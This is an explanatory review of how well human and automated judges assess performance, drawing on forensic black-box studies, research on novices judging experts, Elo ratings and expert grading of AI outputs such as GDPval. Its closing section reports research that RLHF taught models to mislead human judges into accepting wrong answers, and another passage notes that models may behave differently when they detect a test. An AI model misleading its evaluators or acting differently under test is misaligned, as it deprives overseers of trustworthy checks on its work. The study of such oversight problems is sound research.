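*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) covers 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. The non-matching prints came from searches of an FBI database, which returns the prints most similar to the latent print from the crime scene. Examiners correctly identified 62.6% of the matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2%. They wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs as matches. Other examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions but none of the false identifications, so a second,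 independent examiner would probably have caught those errors. But one participant made most of the false identifications, so this result depends heavily on that person's mistakes. The 150 latent prints also came from only 23 people, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, so the set was narrower than the number of responses suggests.

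*Accuracy, Reproducibility and Repeatability of Forensic Footwear Examiner Decisions* reports that footwear examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of their conclusions on non-matching prints, and that a single participant again made most of them.

Trained examiners discriminate much better than untrained people. In one experiment, 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices each judged 24 very difficult pairs from real case files. Half of the pairs matched, and participants could not answer "inconclusive". The experts judged 77% of the matching pairs and 12% of the non-matching pairs to be from the same finger (d′ of about 1.9), while the novices did so for 70% and 52% (d′ of about 0.5). The experts' advantage came mainly from declaring fewer false matches.

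### The dispute over "inconclusive"

The experts' false-alarm rate of 12% is far higher than the rates in the black-box studies. Their pairs were unusually difficult, and they worked under time pressure without their usual tools. They also could not decline a hard comparison, whereas the firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" about 45% of the time. *A call for open science in forensics* lists these inconclusive answers among the main weaknesses of the firearms study, since an examiner's readiness to give them directly affects the measured error rate.

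*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) sets out several ways of counting these answers. The table below applies three of them to all the bullet comparisons above and gives the paper's figures for the fingerprint study that preceded the retest.

| Inconclusive answers | Bullets, false positives | Bullets, false negatives | Fingerprints, false positives | Fingerprints, false negatives |
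|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Counted as errors | 66.2% | 23.4% | 21% | 55% |

The original publications use the method in the top row. Monson and colleagues defend it by arguing that an inconclusive answer cannot be false because it makes no claim about where the bullet came from. A bullet may have hit a wall, or the gun may have left too few marks, and an examiner who says so is doing the job properly. They also argue that the option protects innocent people, because an examiner forced to choose would sometimes make a wrong identification. In their view, adding inconclusive answers to false positives would mix a serious error with a harmless admission of uncertainty.

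Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, objects that the option to answer "inconclusive" hides how well examiners do on hard comparisons. An examiner with this option uses two criteria instead of one, reporting an identification above the upper criterion, an elimination below the lower one, and "inconclusive" between them. Moving the criteria further apart lowers the error rate without improving the examiner's ability to tell samples apart. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, give the extreme case of a method that answers "inconclusive" every time, which never makes an error but is useless.

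For bullets, d′ depends on which answers we count as a "yes". If we count only identifications, the hit rate is 77%, the false-alarm rate is 0.7% and d′ is about 3.2. If we count everything except eliminations, the rates are 97% and 66%, and d′ is about 1.5. Two bell curves with equal spreads would give the same d′ both times, so that model does not fit. This may be partly because the figures combine examiners who follow different rules. About 7% worked in laboratories that did not let them eliminate a gun on the basis of its fine marks, however different those marks looked.

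One compromise would count an inconclusive answer as an error only when the sample contained enough information for a definite one. Dror and Scurich proposed in 2020 that a panel of experts, or the majority of a study's participants, should decide which samples did. But the majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which lone examiners made 45 identifications against a consensus for exclusion, and 36 of those identifications were correct.

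Luby and Kadane test whether inconclusive answers cluster on particular samples or on particular examiners, which avoids having to judge individual answers. If every examiner answers "inconclusive" on the same quarter of the samples, those samples are probably poor, but if a quarter of the examiners answer "inconclusive" on every sample, the cause is the examiners. Luby and Kadane measure how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners, as a share of that variation plus the variation between samples. For matching pairs, this share was 6.5% for fingerprints and 53% for bullets. For non-matching bullets, it reached 74% among examiners who were willing to rule out a match based on fine marks. Whether a firearms examiner reached a conclusion therefore depended heavily on who the examiner was. This doesn't prove that the inconclusive answers were mistakes, since some examiners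 may have been more cautious, and a set of equally difficult bullets would also raise the share.

An inconclusive answer can also be evidence for or against a match. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases and answered "inconclusive" for 36% of the non-matching pairs but only 6% of the matching ones. An inconclusive result therefore favored innocence, and the researchers urge prosecutors to disclose such results to the defense. Fingerprint examiners showed the opposite tendency in the data that Luby and Kadane analyzed, failing to reach a conclusion about 2.2 times as often on matching pairs as on non-matching ones.

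Swofford and colleagues recommend reporting how often examiners gave each verdict for matching and for non-matching samples. This seems best because readers who disagree about how to count inconclusive answers can then calculate whichever rate they prefer. They could not recover the full results from two error rates alone.

### Examiners who do not answer

Black-box studies also lose information when examiners drop out or skip comparisons. Khan and Carriquiry examined a palm-print study in which 44% of the examiners who enrolled answered none of the comparisons used for the false-positive rate. The rest left 37% of those comparisons unanswered. If examiners tend to skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the published rate is too low. Khan and Carriquiry calculate that a reported error rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4%, or more than 28% if inconclusive answers also count as missing.

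These higher figures are model estimates, because nobody knows what the missing answers would have been. Khan and Carriquiry call for releasing more data rather than relying on their models. Monson and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who left the firearms study early and those who stayed. But that comparison excludes people who returned no answers, and only 173 of the 256 examiners who expressed interest took part. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) finds faults of design or statistics throughout this literature.

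### What a single verdict is worth

A jury cannot work out how likely a reported match is to be right from an error rate alone, even a perfectly measured one. Smith and Neal (2021), in *The distinction between discriminability and reliability in forensic science*, define discriminability as how well a procedure separates matching from non-matching samples, and they argue that scientists should try to maximize it. They use reliability to mean how far a court can trust the evidence in front of it, which depends on discriminability, the examiner's criterion for declaring a match, and how common true matches are among the samples examined.

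Suppose that an examiner identifies 75% of matching bullets and 0.66% of non-matching ones. A reported match is then 0.75/0.0066, or about 114, times as likely if the suspect's gun fired the bullet as if it did not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds as follows:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio.

If the other evidence makes it equally likely that the gun did or did not fire the bullet, the odds that it did are 1 to 1 before the examiner reports a match and 114 to 1 afterwards, so the match is about 99% likely to be right. If the police instead test guns almost at random, only one in 1,000 may be the source. Among 100,000 such comparisons, 100 would involve the right gun, and the examiner would identify 75 of them. The other 99,900 would produce about 659 false matches. Only 75 of the 734 reported matches, or about 10%, would then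 be right, even though the examiner is equally skilled in both cases.

The latent fingerprint black box study's false-positive rate of 0.1% is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners reported as matches. The National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* incorrectly says the rate means that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they reported a match. If one candidate in 1,000 were the source, an examiner with this false-positive rate who identified 75% of true matches would be wrong in more than half of the reported matches.

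By the same calculation, an auditor who falsely accuses only 0.66% of honest AI models will still make mostly false accusations if dishonest models are rare enough.

### How a lower threshold weakens the evidence

An examiner's threshold for an identification can shift without anyone, including the examiner, noticing. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a signal detection model to the original fingerprint study. In the model, the similarity of non-matching pairs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while matching pairs have a mean of 3.52 and a wider spread. The examiners' threshold was 2.97, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 500.

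Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cuts the likelihood ratio roughly in half, to about 250. The original threshold lies far out in the tail of the non-matching curve, so this small shift doubles the share of non-matching pairs above the threshold, from about 0.15% to 0.30%. It adds relatively few correct identifications, because most matching pairs were already above the original threshold. At a threshold of 2, the examiner identifies 88% of matching pairs, but the likelihood ratio is only 38.7. If one candidate in 1,000 is the source, a reported match is about 33% likely to be right at the original threshold and about 4% likely at a threshold of 2.

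An examiner might lower the threshold for declaring a match after learning that the suspect has confessed. A confession may make guilt more likely, but it does not change how similar two prints from different fingers would look. Thompson describes a "criminalist's paradox", in which an examiner who considers the confession may be right more often while making the court's verdict less accurate. The jury hears about both the confession and the fingerprint match, and if it treats them as independent, it counts the confession twice.

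Thresholds also differ between people. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the variation between fingerprint examiners to unwritten individual thresholds. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (Aggadi, Coon and Busey, 2025) reports a study in which 56 examiners compared 14 borderline pairs, along with two latent prints revealed a piece at a time. Examiners who reported more stress, or a stronger need for definite answers, made more identifications, which Aggadi and colleagues interpret as a lower threshold. But the 14 borderline pairs all matched, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for them, and the extra identifications could also reflect better discrimination.

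### Where the comparison with AI stops

The examiners in these studies knew they were taking a test, and critics suspect they were more careful than usual. Unlike the marks on a bullet, a language model's behavior can change when the model detects a test, so an evaluator's error rate on one set of models may not hold for a model that has learned what evaluators look for.

Researchers also know where a bullet came from because they fired the gun, but they rarely know an AI model's dispositions unless they trained them into it. Like the taste tests, these studies don't ask evaluators to judge anything more capable than themselves.

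## People judging the intelligence and expertise of others

Patients have to choose doctors without knowing medicine, and jurors have to decide between expert witnesses in subjects they have never studied. Unlike the food tasters and firearms examiners, they are judging people who know more than they do.

### Socrates on doctors and quacks

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. His companion Critias has suggested that temperance is a "science of science", a general ability to recognize what oneself and other people know. Socrates objects that this ability would reveal only that the doctor has some kind of knowledge, not that he knows medicine. To find that out, one would have to check whether what he says and does about health and disease is right, which nobody without medical knowledge could do. Socrates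 concludes that people can recognize expertise only in their own craft.

The argument assumes that a judge must check the doctor's statements and treatments directly. A patient who can't do that may still notice that their fever has gone. But many fevers go away by themselves, so a recovery is weak evidence of skill unless the patient also knows how similar people fared with other doctors, or without one.

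### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He assumes that the novice has no opinions about the subject worth relying on, and lists five things the novice could use instead: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts by people who know the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

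Most of an expert's argument rests on claims that a novice can't check. Goldman suggests that the novice can still watch how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. The novice only has to judge whether the answers address the objections, not whether they are correct, but even that can take some knowledge of the subject. Goldman also warns that a quick, smooth reply may reflect coaching.

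Counting the experts on each side requires no knowledge of the subject, but the count can mislead. Goldman shows why with a likelihood ratio, like the one for a reported bullet match. If expert X asserts a claim H and expert Y agrees, the odds that H is true are multiplied by

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H false)].

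Suppose two experts, X and Y, each endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If they judge independently, each endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, so two endorsements turn even odds into 16 to 1. If Y repeats whatever X says, Y's endorsement adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The same is true if Y endorses only 40% of the claims X endorses, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. A novice therefore needs to know how the experts came to agree, which is harder to find out than how many agree.

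Credentials also let a novice choose an expert without learning the subject, but only because somebody else has judged the expert. Socrates could still ask how the novice knows the examiners were real doctors.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, versus 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can find out who paid for a study without knowing any pharmacology. Knowing the funder is a reason to trust a company's expert less, but it doesn't show that the other expert is competent. It also helps little when a whole field shares the same bias.

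Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone can check that today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to on that day. Someone whose predictions of this kind repeatedly come true must know something that the novice doesn't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the expert had thousands of possible answers to choose from, as a doctor does when prescribing a medicine. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend, and so have a basis for trusting credentials that they lacked before.

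Novices can use track records to judge experts only when they can compare the records fairly. Suppose that one doctor cures 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones, while a better doctor cures all the mild cases and 60% of the severe ones. If the first sees 90 mild and 10 severe cases, he cures 86 of his 100 patients. If the better doctor sees 10 mild and 90 severe cases, she cures 64. A novice who counts recoveries will choose the worse doctor, and to correct the count he would need to know which cases were severe. Often the novice has no record to consult. Goldman points out that a juror can't investigate how often each witness has been right before.

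### Judging intelligence from a minute of video

In *The good judge of intelligence*, the psychologists Heine, Zimmermann, Leising and Dufner tested how accurately people judge intelligence from impressions when they have no track record to go on, and who judges it best. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiment in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*. The judges, 198 people in Germany who were mostly university students, watched one-minute videos of 50 people who read out a weather report, explained the word "symmetry", described something they had recently enjoyed or took part in a short role-play. After each video, the judges rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with the person's scores on three intelligence tests, which the judges also took.

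More intelligent judges tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen judges will be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. With 198 judges, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.33. Judges who were good at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives also did somewhat better, while empathy, openness and gender made no difference.

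So intelligence is a poor guide to who will judge well in this setting. The correlation compares judges with one another and would be the same if all of them were much worse, so it doesn't show that the less intelligent judges were good at the task. It also doesn't show whether judges had more trouble with people more intelligent than themselves, because each judge's accuracy covers all 50 videos.

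The setting itself may have kept the correlation small. Psychologists often analyze judgements of this kind with the "lens model", in which a judge sees cues, such as a person's vocabulary, and infers something hidden from them. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the equation. Without a term that is usually small, it is

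accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ.

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Rₑ is how well the cues predict the truth, Rₛ is how consistently the judge uses them, and G is how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting. Suppose the cues in a one-minute video correlate 0.5 with intelligence. Even a perfect judge can't do better than 0.5. A judge with a G of 0.9 and an Rₛ of 0.8 reaches 0.36, and a judge with the same Rₛ but a G of 0.7 reaches 0.28. Better cues would raise both scores and widen the gap between them.

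Expertise doesn't always help with such judgements either. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an earlier review by Karelaia and Hogarth in which experts were less accurate than novices overall, although that review did not account for differences between fields.

The good judges of intelligence relied on how clearly people spoke, what they said, and the vocabulary they used. Most listeners can notice these cues, which may be why ordinary people can judge intelligence at all. In a study by Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, 729 speed-daters also rated the more intelligent people they met as more intelligent. But these cues work only as long as clear, sophisticated speech correlates with intelligence, so they would be much less useful for judging language models, which can write fluently about things they get wrong.

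### Weak performers who grade other people's tests

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) tested more directly whether people need to be good at a task to judge how well others do it. Kruger and Dunning gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later, they invited back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each of these students received five tests that other students had completed and estimated how many answers were right on each.

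The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Over the five tests, the top students' estimates were off by a total of 9.2 questions and the bottom students' by 17.4, or about three and a half questions per test. The bottom students had averaged 9.2 right answers on their own tests, while the tests they graded averaged about 13, so they were mostly judging people who were better than they were. They graded poorly, but the grades they gave still tended to rise with the true scores.

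Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, argues that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognize both their own mistakes and other people's best ideas. He calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator". In SmartPlanet's interview *Why 40% of us think we're in the top 5%*, he describes experiments in which people estimated other students' scores on a reasoning test. Nearly everyone could tell when a student had only four of 20 answers right. But on average they thought a student with a perfect score had got just 12 or 13 right, and offering them up to $50 for a correct estimate did not help. Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say* reports the same pattern, with people agreeing on the worst performers but failing to recognize the best.

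Dunning's explanation is that people mark a correct answer wrong when it differs from their own. A little arithmetic shows how this could produce the pattern. Suppose that each of the 20 questions has five possible answers, that wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options, and that a judge counts an answer as right whenever it matches her own. If the judge is right on a share p of the questions and the test-taker on a share q, the average grade is

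20 × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/4].

| Test-taker's true score | Grade from a judge who would score 4 | Grade from a judge who would score 12 | Grade from a judge who would score 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

Every judge gives the worst test the right grade, because its answers are guesses and match anybody's answers a fifth of the time. A judge can't give a perfect test a higher grade than she would score herself. A judge who is guessing gives every test the same grade, but one who would score 12 ranks the three tests correctly, though she underestimates the differences between them.

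She has more trouble when the tests are close in quality. If she compares a perfect test with one that has two mistakes, and everyone's mistakes are random, she will grade the perfect test higher about 73% of the time, give both the same grade 21% of the time and get the order wrong 6% of the time. But real mistakes are not random, since people tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answers. If the two mistakes are ones she would also make, she will give the imperfect test a 14 and the perfect one a 12.

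Asking more people doesn't solve this problem if they have the same gaps. Dunning warns that relying on the wisdom of crowds can mislead an organization when too few people recognize the best idea. If 11 people vote independently and each has a 40% chance of picking the better of two proposals, the majority will pick it only about 25% of the time.

A judge can also be good at noticing one kind of mistake and poor at noticing another. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a study in which nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. Of the mistakes the instructor saw, the students noticed 92% of those with gloves but only 15% of those with swabs. A test of their judgement that included only glove mistakes would have made them look nearly as good as the instructor.

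Some gaps in people's ability to judge answers are easy to close. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems, then gave half the students a short lesson in how to solve them. All the students then marked their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, those who had taken the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of the ten correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. But the lesson worked by removing the capability gap, and an evaluator of a far more capable system may have no such lesson.

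### The statistical criticism

The 1999 paper is best known for a different finding, that the worst performers overestimate themselves the most. Students in the bottom quarter on the grammar test did better than about 10% of their peers on average, but thought they had done better than 61%. Several researchers have argued that this "Dunning–Kruger effect" is mostly a statistical artifact.

One reason is regression to the mean. A test score reflects luck as well as ability, so the students with the lowest scores include many who were unlucky. Even if students know exactly how good they are and predict their scores from that, the lowest scorers will seem to overestimate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that scores have limits, so a student who scores close to 0 can hardly guess too low and one who scores close to 100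 can hardly guess too high. They asked 665 students in Moscow to predict their exam grades, and a model with random errors and these limits fitted the predictions almost perfectly.

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) had 151 people solve visual puzzles with two possible answers and rate their confidence in each choice. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, which contradicts the popular belief that incompetent people are especially sure of themselves. Their confidence was also a worse guide to which of their answers were right. But relative to how well they could solve the puzzles, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as anyone else's.

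This criticism mostly doesn't affect the claim about judging others. Kruger and Dunning sorted graders by their own test scores but checked the grades they gave against the actual scores of the people they graded, so a grader's bad luck on the first test can't by itself produce errors in grading. The maximum score does matter for the perfect test, because nobody can overrate it. But if people were just unsure and moved every estimate toward the middle, they would also have overrated the test with four right answers, and Dunning reports that they judged it accurately.

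The grading experiment had only 36 graders with five tests each, and the difference between the groups was barely significant. However, the results of McIntosh and colleagues support its general point, since they suggest that weak performers judge badly because they lack information, not because they make poor use of the information they have.

### Ranking chess players by results

A person who doesn't know the rules of chess can find out which of two grandmasters is stronger by looking up their ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the player who performs better in a game wins it. The same model describes a taster who picks the stronger of two samples, so a gap of 200 points corresponds to a d′ of 1 and the stronger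 player should score 76%.

A slightly different curve, now in common use, gives almost the same figures. If player A has a rating of R_A and player B has a rating of R_B, the score to expect from A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes to

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

where S is the actual score and K sets how far a single game can move a rating.

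Suppose A has 1,600 points, B has 1,800 and K is 20. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If A wins, A gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, A loses only about 5 points to B, because B was the likelier winner. If they draw, A gains about 5 points from B. Players whose ratings are too low therefore tend to gain points until their results match their expected scores.

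The formula also deals with the problem of the two doctors. A player earns few points for beating weak opponents, and opponents' strength is also estimated from results, so nobody has to judge how hard each game was. Two players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents. This assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next, and it works less well if some players have a style that particular opponents can't handle.

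Novices can use chess ratings because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge it. An arbiter can confirm checkmate without being able to say which move decided the game. Ratings can also be more accurate than players' opinions of themselves. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), cited in UCLA Anderson Review, found that tournament players remained overconfident despite years of precise public feedback.

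Few kinds of expert work produce a clear winner the way chess does. Researchers can still calculate Elo ratings for essays or medical advice by having people vote for the better of two answers, but the ratings then measure what the voters prefer, including any blind spots they share. Researchers have also used the Elo scale to describe how far an AI system's ability exceeds its overseer's, and they plot the overseer's chance of success against the Elo gap.

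Even in chess, a rating measures only a player's results. A player who secretly gets moves from a computer gains points just as an honest player with the same results would, so organizers need other evidence to tell them apart.

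## Professionals comparing work done by AI systems

Researchers often ask professionals to compare AI systems' work in their own field, such as contracts or care plans, when no system's output is clearly best.

### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built for comparing the work of AI systems. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each. A task takes an experienced person about seven hours on average.

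To score a model, the researchers gave its work and the human's work, unlabeled, to another professional in the same occupation. This grader read the request and any accompanying files, then chose the better work or called it a tie. Comparisons took over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three professionals graded each attempt.

The graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

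GDPval has no reference answer apart from the graders' preferences, so the researchers measured agreement instead of accuracy. They scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as ½, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Average agreement was 70.8% between two professionals and 65.7% between a professional and an automated grader based on GPT-5. These figures are not the share of identical verdicts, because a tie counts as half an agreement with either preference.

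The researchers also asked other professionals to reassess work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. In about 23% of these ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's work was better.

### From agreement to accuracy

With some assumptions, the agreement rate shows how accurate the graders could be. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair is truly better, that there are no ties, and that each grader picks the better one with probability p, independently of the other grader. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

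agreement = p² + (1 − p)²,

and therefore

p = ½ · [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)].

For an agreement of 0.708, the square root is 0.645 and p is about 0.82, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3 by the formula for a choice between two items. This assumes that graders do better than chance, because the equation has a second solution in which they are right only 18% of the time. If the automated grader is right with probability a, it agrees with a professional at a rate of pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). Setting this rate to 0.657 gives an a of about 0.74. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to an eight-point gap in accuracy.

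The assumption that every pair is equally hard is unrealistic. If instead 42% of pairs have an obvious winner and graders guess on the rest, they will agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others. That again gives 71% agreement, but they will also be right only 71% of the time. Variation in difficulty can only lower the average accuracy that fits a given rate of agreement, so 82% is best read as an upper limit on accuracy.

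Graders may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose one accountant cares most about correct totals and another about a clear layout. If they choose different spreadsheets, neither has made a mistake, and there may be no single right answer for p to measure.

### How much a panel helps

If three independent graders are each right 82% of the time, the majority is right with probability

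p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

or about 92%. A panel of five would reach 96%. But if graders see the obvious winners and guess on everything else, a panel of any size stays at 71%, because a majority of guesses is still a guess.

Panels also help less when graders make the same mistakes, such as when a fabricated statistic convinces all of them. To model this, suppose that all graders give the same verdict in a share r of pairs, and that this verdict is right with probability p. In the other pairs, they judge independently. The correlation between two graders' errors is then r, and they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). The table shows which accuracies fit the observed agreement of 70.8%.

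| Correlation between errors (r) | Each grader right | Majority of three right | Gain from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 92% | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 80% | 88% | 9 points |
| 0.2 | 76% | 84% | 8 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| 0.4 | 58% | 61% | 2 points |

When graders share errors, some of their agreement comes from being wrong together. Each grader is then less accurate than the same agreement rate would imply if errors were independent, and adding more graders improves accuracy less. If the correlation between errors were about 0.42, graders could agree 71% of the time while being no more accurate than chance. The correlation for GDPval's graders is unknown, but it averaged 0.21 among the model judges that Hossain and colleagues studied.

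### What happens as the models improve

In the first results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% in December 2025, and a later conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues puts the top model at roughly 74%, counting ties. The poster has no new figure for agreement between experts, but the original study suggests that experts agree less as models improve. Agreement was highest for the least capable models because, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, those models' work was easier to distinguish from a human's.

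Part of the decline in agreement would occur even if graders could not tell which tasks a model did well. Graders preferred the work of GPT-4o, an older model, in 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each chose its work at random that often would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of comparisons, the same calculation gives only 52%. High agreement about a weak model can therefore mean little more than that graders recognize its work is usually worse.

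Grading errors also limit how high a model can score. If graders pick the wrong work in 18% of pairs, a model that always does better work than the human will win only 82% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human's work with that of increasingly strong models, which would leave room for further improvement. Graders would then compare two pieces of work that might both be better than their own.

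Noisy individual verdicts can still produce a clear ranking of models. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), pairs of business experts assessed six models' answers to 413 questions about European business decisions. The correlation between two experts' rankings of the same answers was 0.34 (Kendall's τ), which means they agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs of answers. Yet each model's average score differed from that of the next model in the ranking by far more than chance would explain, and about 100 questions would have been enough to separate them. Averaging cancels out the experts' random errors, but it does not remove any preferences they share.

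When the experts used a checklist written by the question's author, τ rose to 0.43, which means about 72% of pairs were in the same order. Tasters also improved when they knew what to look for, and by much more.

The best model met the passing standard on 57% of the EuroExec questions, while human answers to a sample of 33 questions met it 92% of the time. The question writers had revised the questions, about 30 times on average, until a language model failed the checklist, which may explain why the result seems to contradict GDPval. They also wrote the human answers.

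### Judges who rank the same systems differently

The ranking can also depend on which professionals make the comparisons. *CLINB* (Chen Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that people had typed into a climate chatbot. One group of judges, the Experts, was mostly PhD students and postdocs. Another, the Scientists, was six senior academics, five of whom had held leading roles in major climate assessments. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, using scoring guides that the Scientists had approved. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings. People wrote the "Edited answers" with help from a weaker Gemini model.

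| System | Experts | Scientists | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1115 | 1149 | 1135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1015 | 943 | 969 |
| Edited answers | 1015 | 910 | 945 |
| OpenAI o3 | 950 | 959 | 1018 |
| GPT-5 | 906 | 1040 | 1150 |

The Experts ranked GPT-5 last, the Scientists ranked it second and the model judge ranked it first. By the standard Elo formula, the Experts would prefer GPT-5's answer to Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 35% of the time, and the Scientists would prefer it about 64%.

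Chen Huebscher and colleagues suspect that familiarity bias helps explain why the Experts ranked GPT-5 last. The Experts had already spent a long time editing and comparing answers drafted by a Gemini model and may have grown used to its style, whereas GPT-5 wrote more tersely and used more mathematical notation. The researchers did not test this explanation. Their results also suggest another, because the Experts marked GPT-5 down for its lack of images, which mattered less to the Scientists. When the Experts rated knowledge alone, GPT-5 came third of the five, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its last place therefore seems to owe a lot to what the Experts wanted from an answer, and does not show that they failed to recognize its knowledge.

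The Scientists' ranking is also too uncertain to use as a reference answer. It is based on 72 comparisons, which the researchers picked from cases where the Experts and the model judge disagreed, and each rating could be off by more than 100 points in either direction.

A third group, the Advocates, came from an organization that runs public workshops on climate change. The Experts rated answers edited by Advocates above those edited by other Experts, so the Advocates were evidently good at producing answers. Chen Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the Advocates were worse at telling answers apart, because they gave three of the four kinds of answer nearly equal ratings. This is weak evidence, since the Advocates rated the fourth kind much lower and their ratings covered a wider range than the Experts'.

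### Models trained to win approval

Developers also use people's judgements to train the models being judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgements of a model's answers, trains a second model to predict those judgements, and trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch.

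Researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had worked without a time limit, and the researchers checked each program with an average of 34 tests.

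For the reading questions, the researchers tried feedback based on judgements of similar answers and feedback based on general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the checks the students wrote.

| Task and feedback | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
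|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were correct only slightly more often after training. In the first row, people did worse than chance.

Changes in the overall approval rate suggest that false alarms rose because people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and probably not just because they had become readier to approve. Accepting one more answer raises the approval rate, and it also raises the error rate if the answer is wrong or lowers it if the answer is right. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and errors by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all of the extra approval went to wrong ones. In the first reading experiment, approval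 rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so people must also have rejected more right answers.

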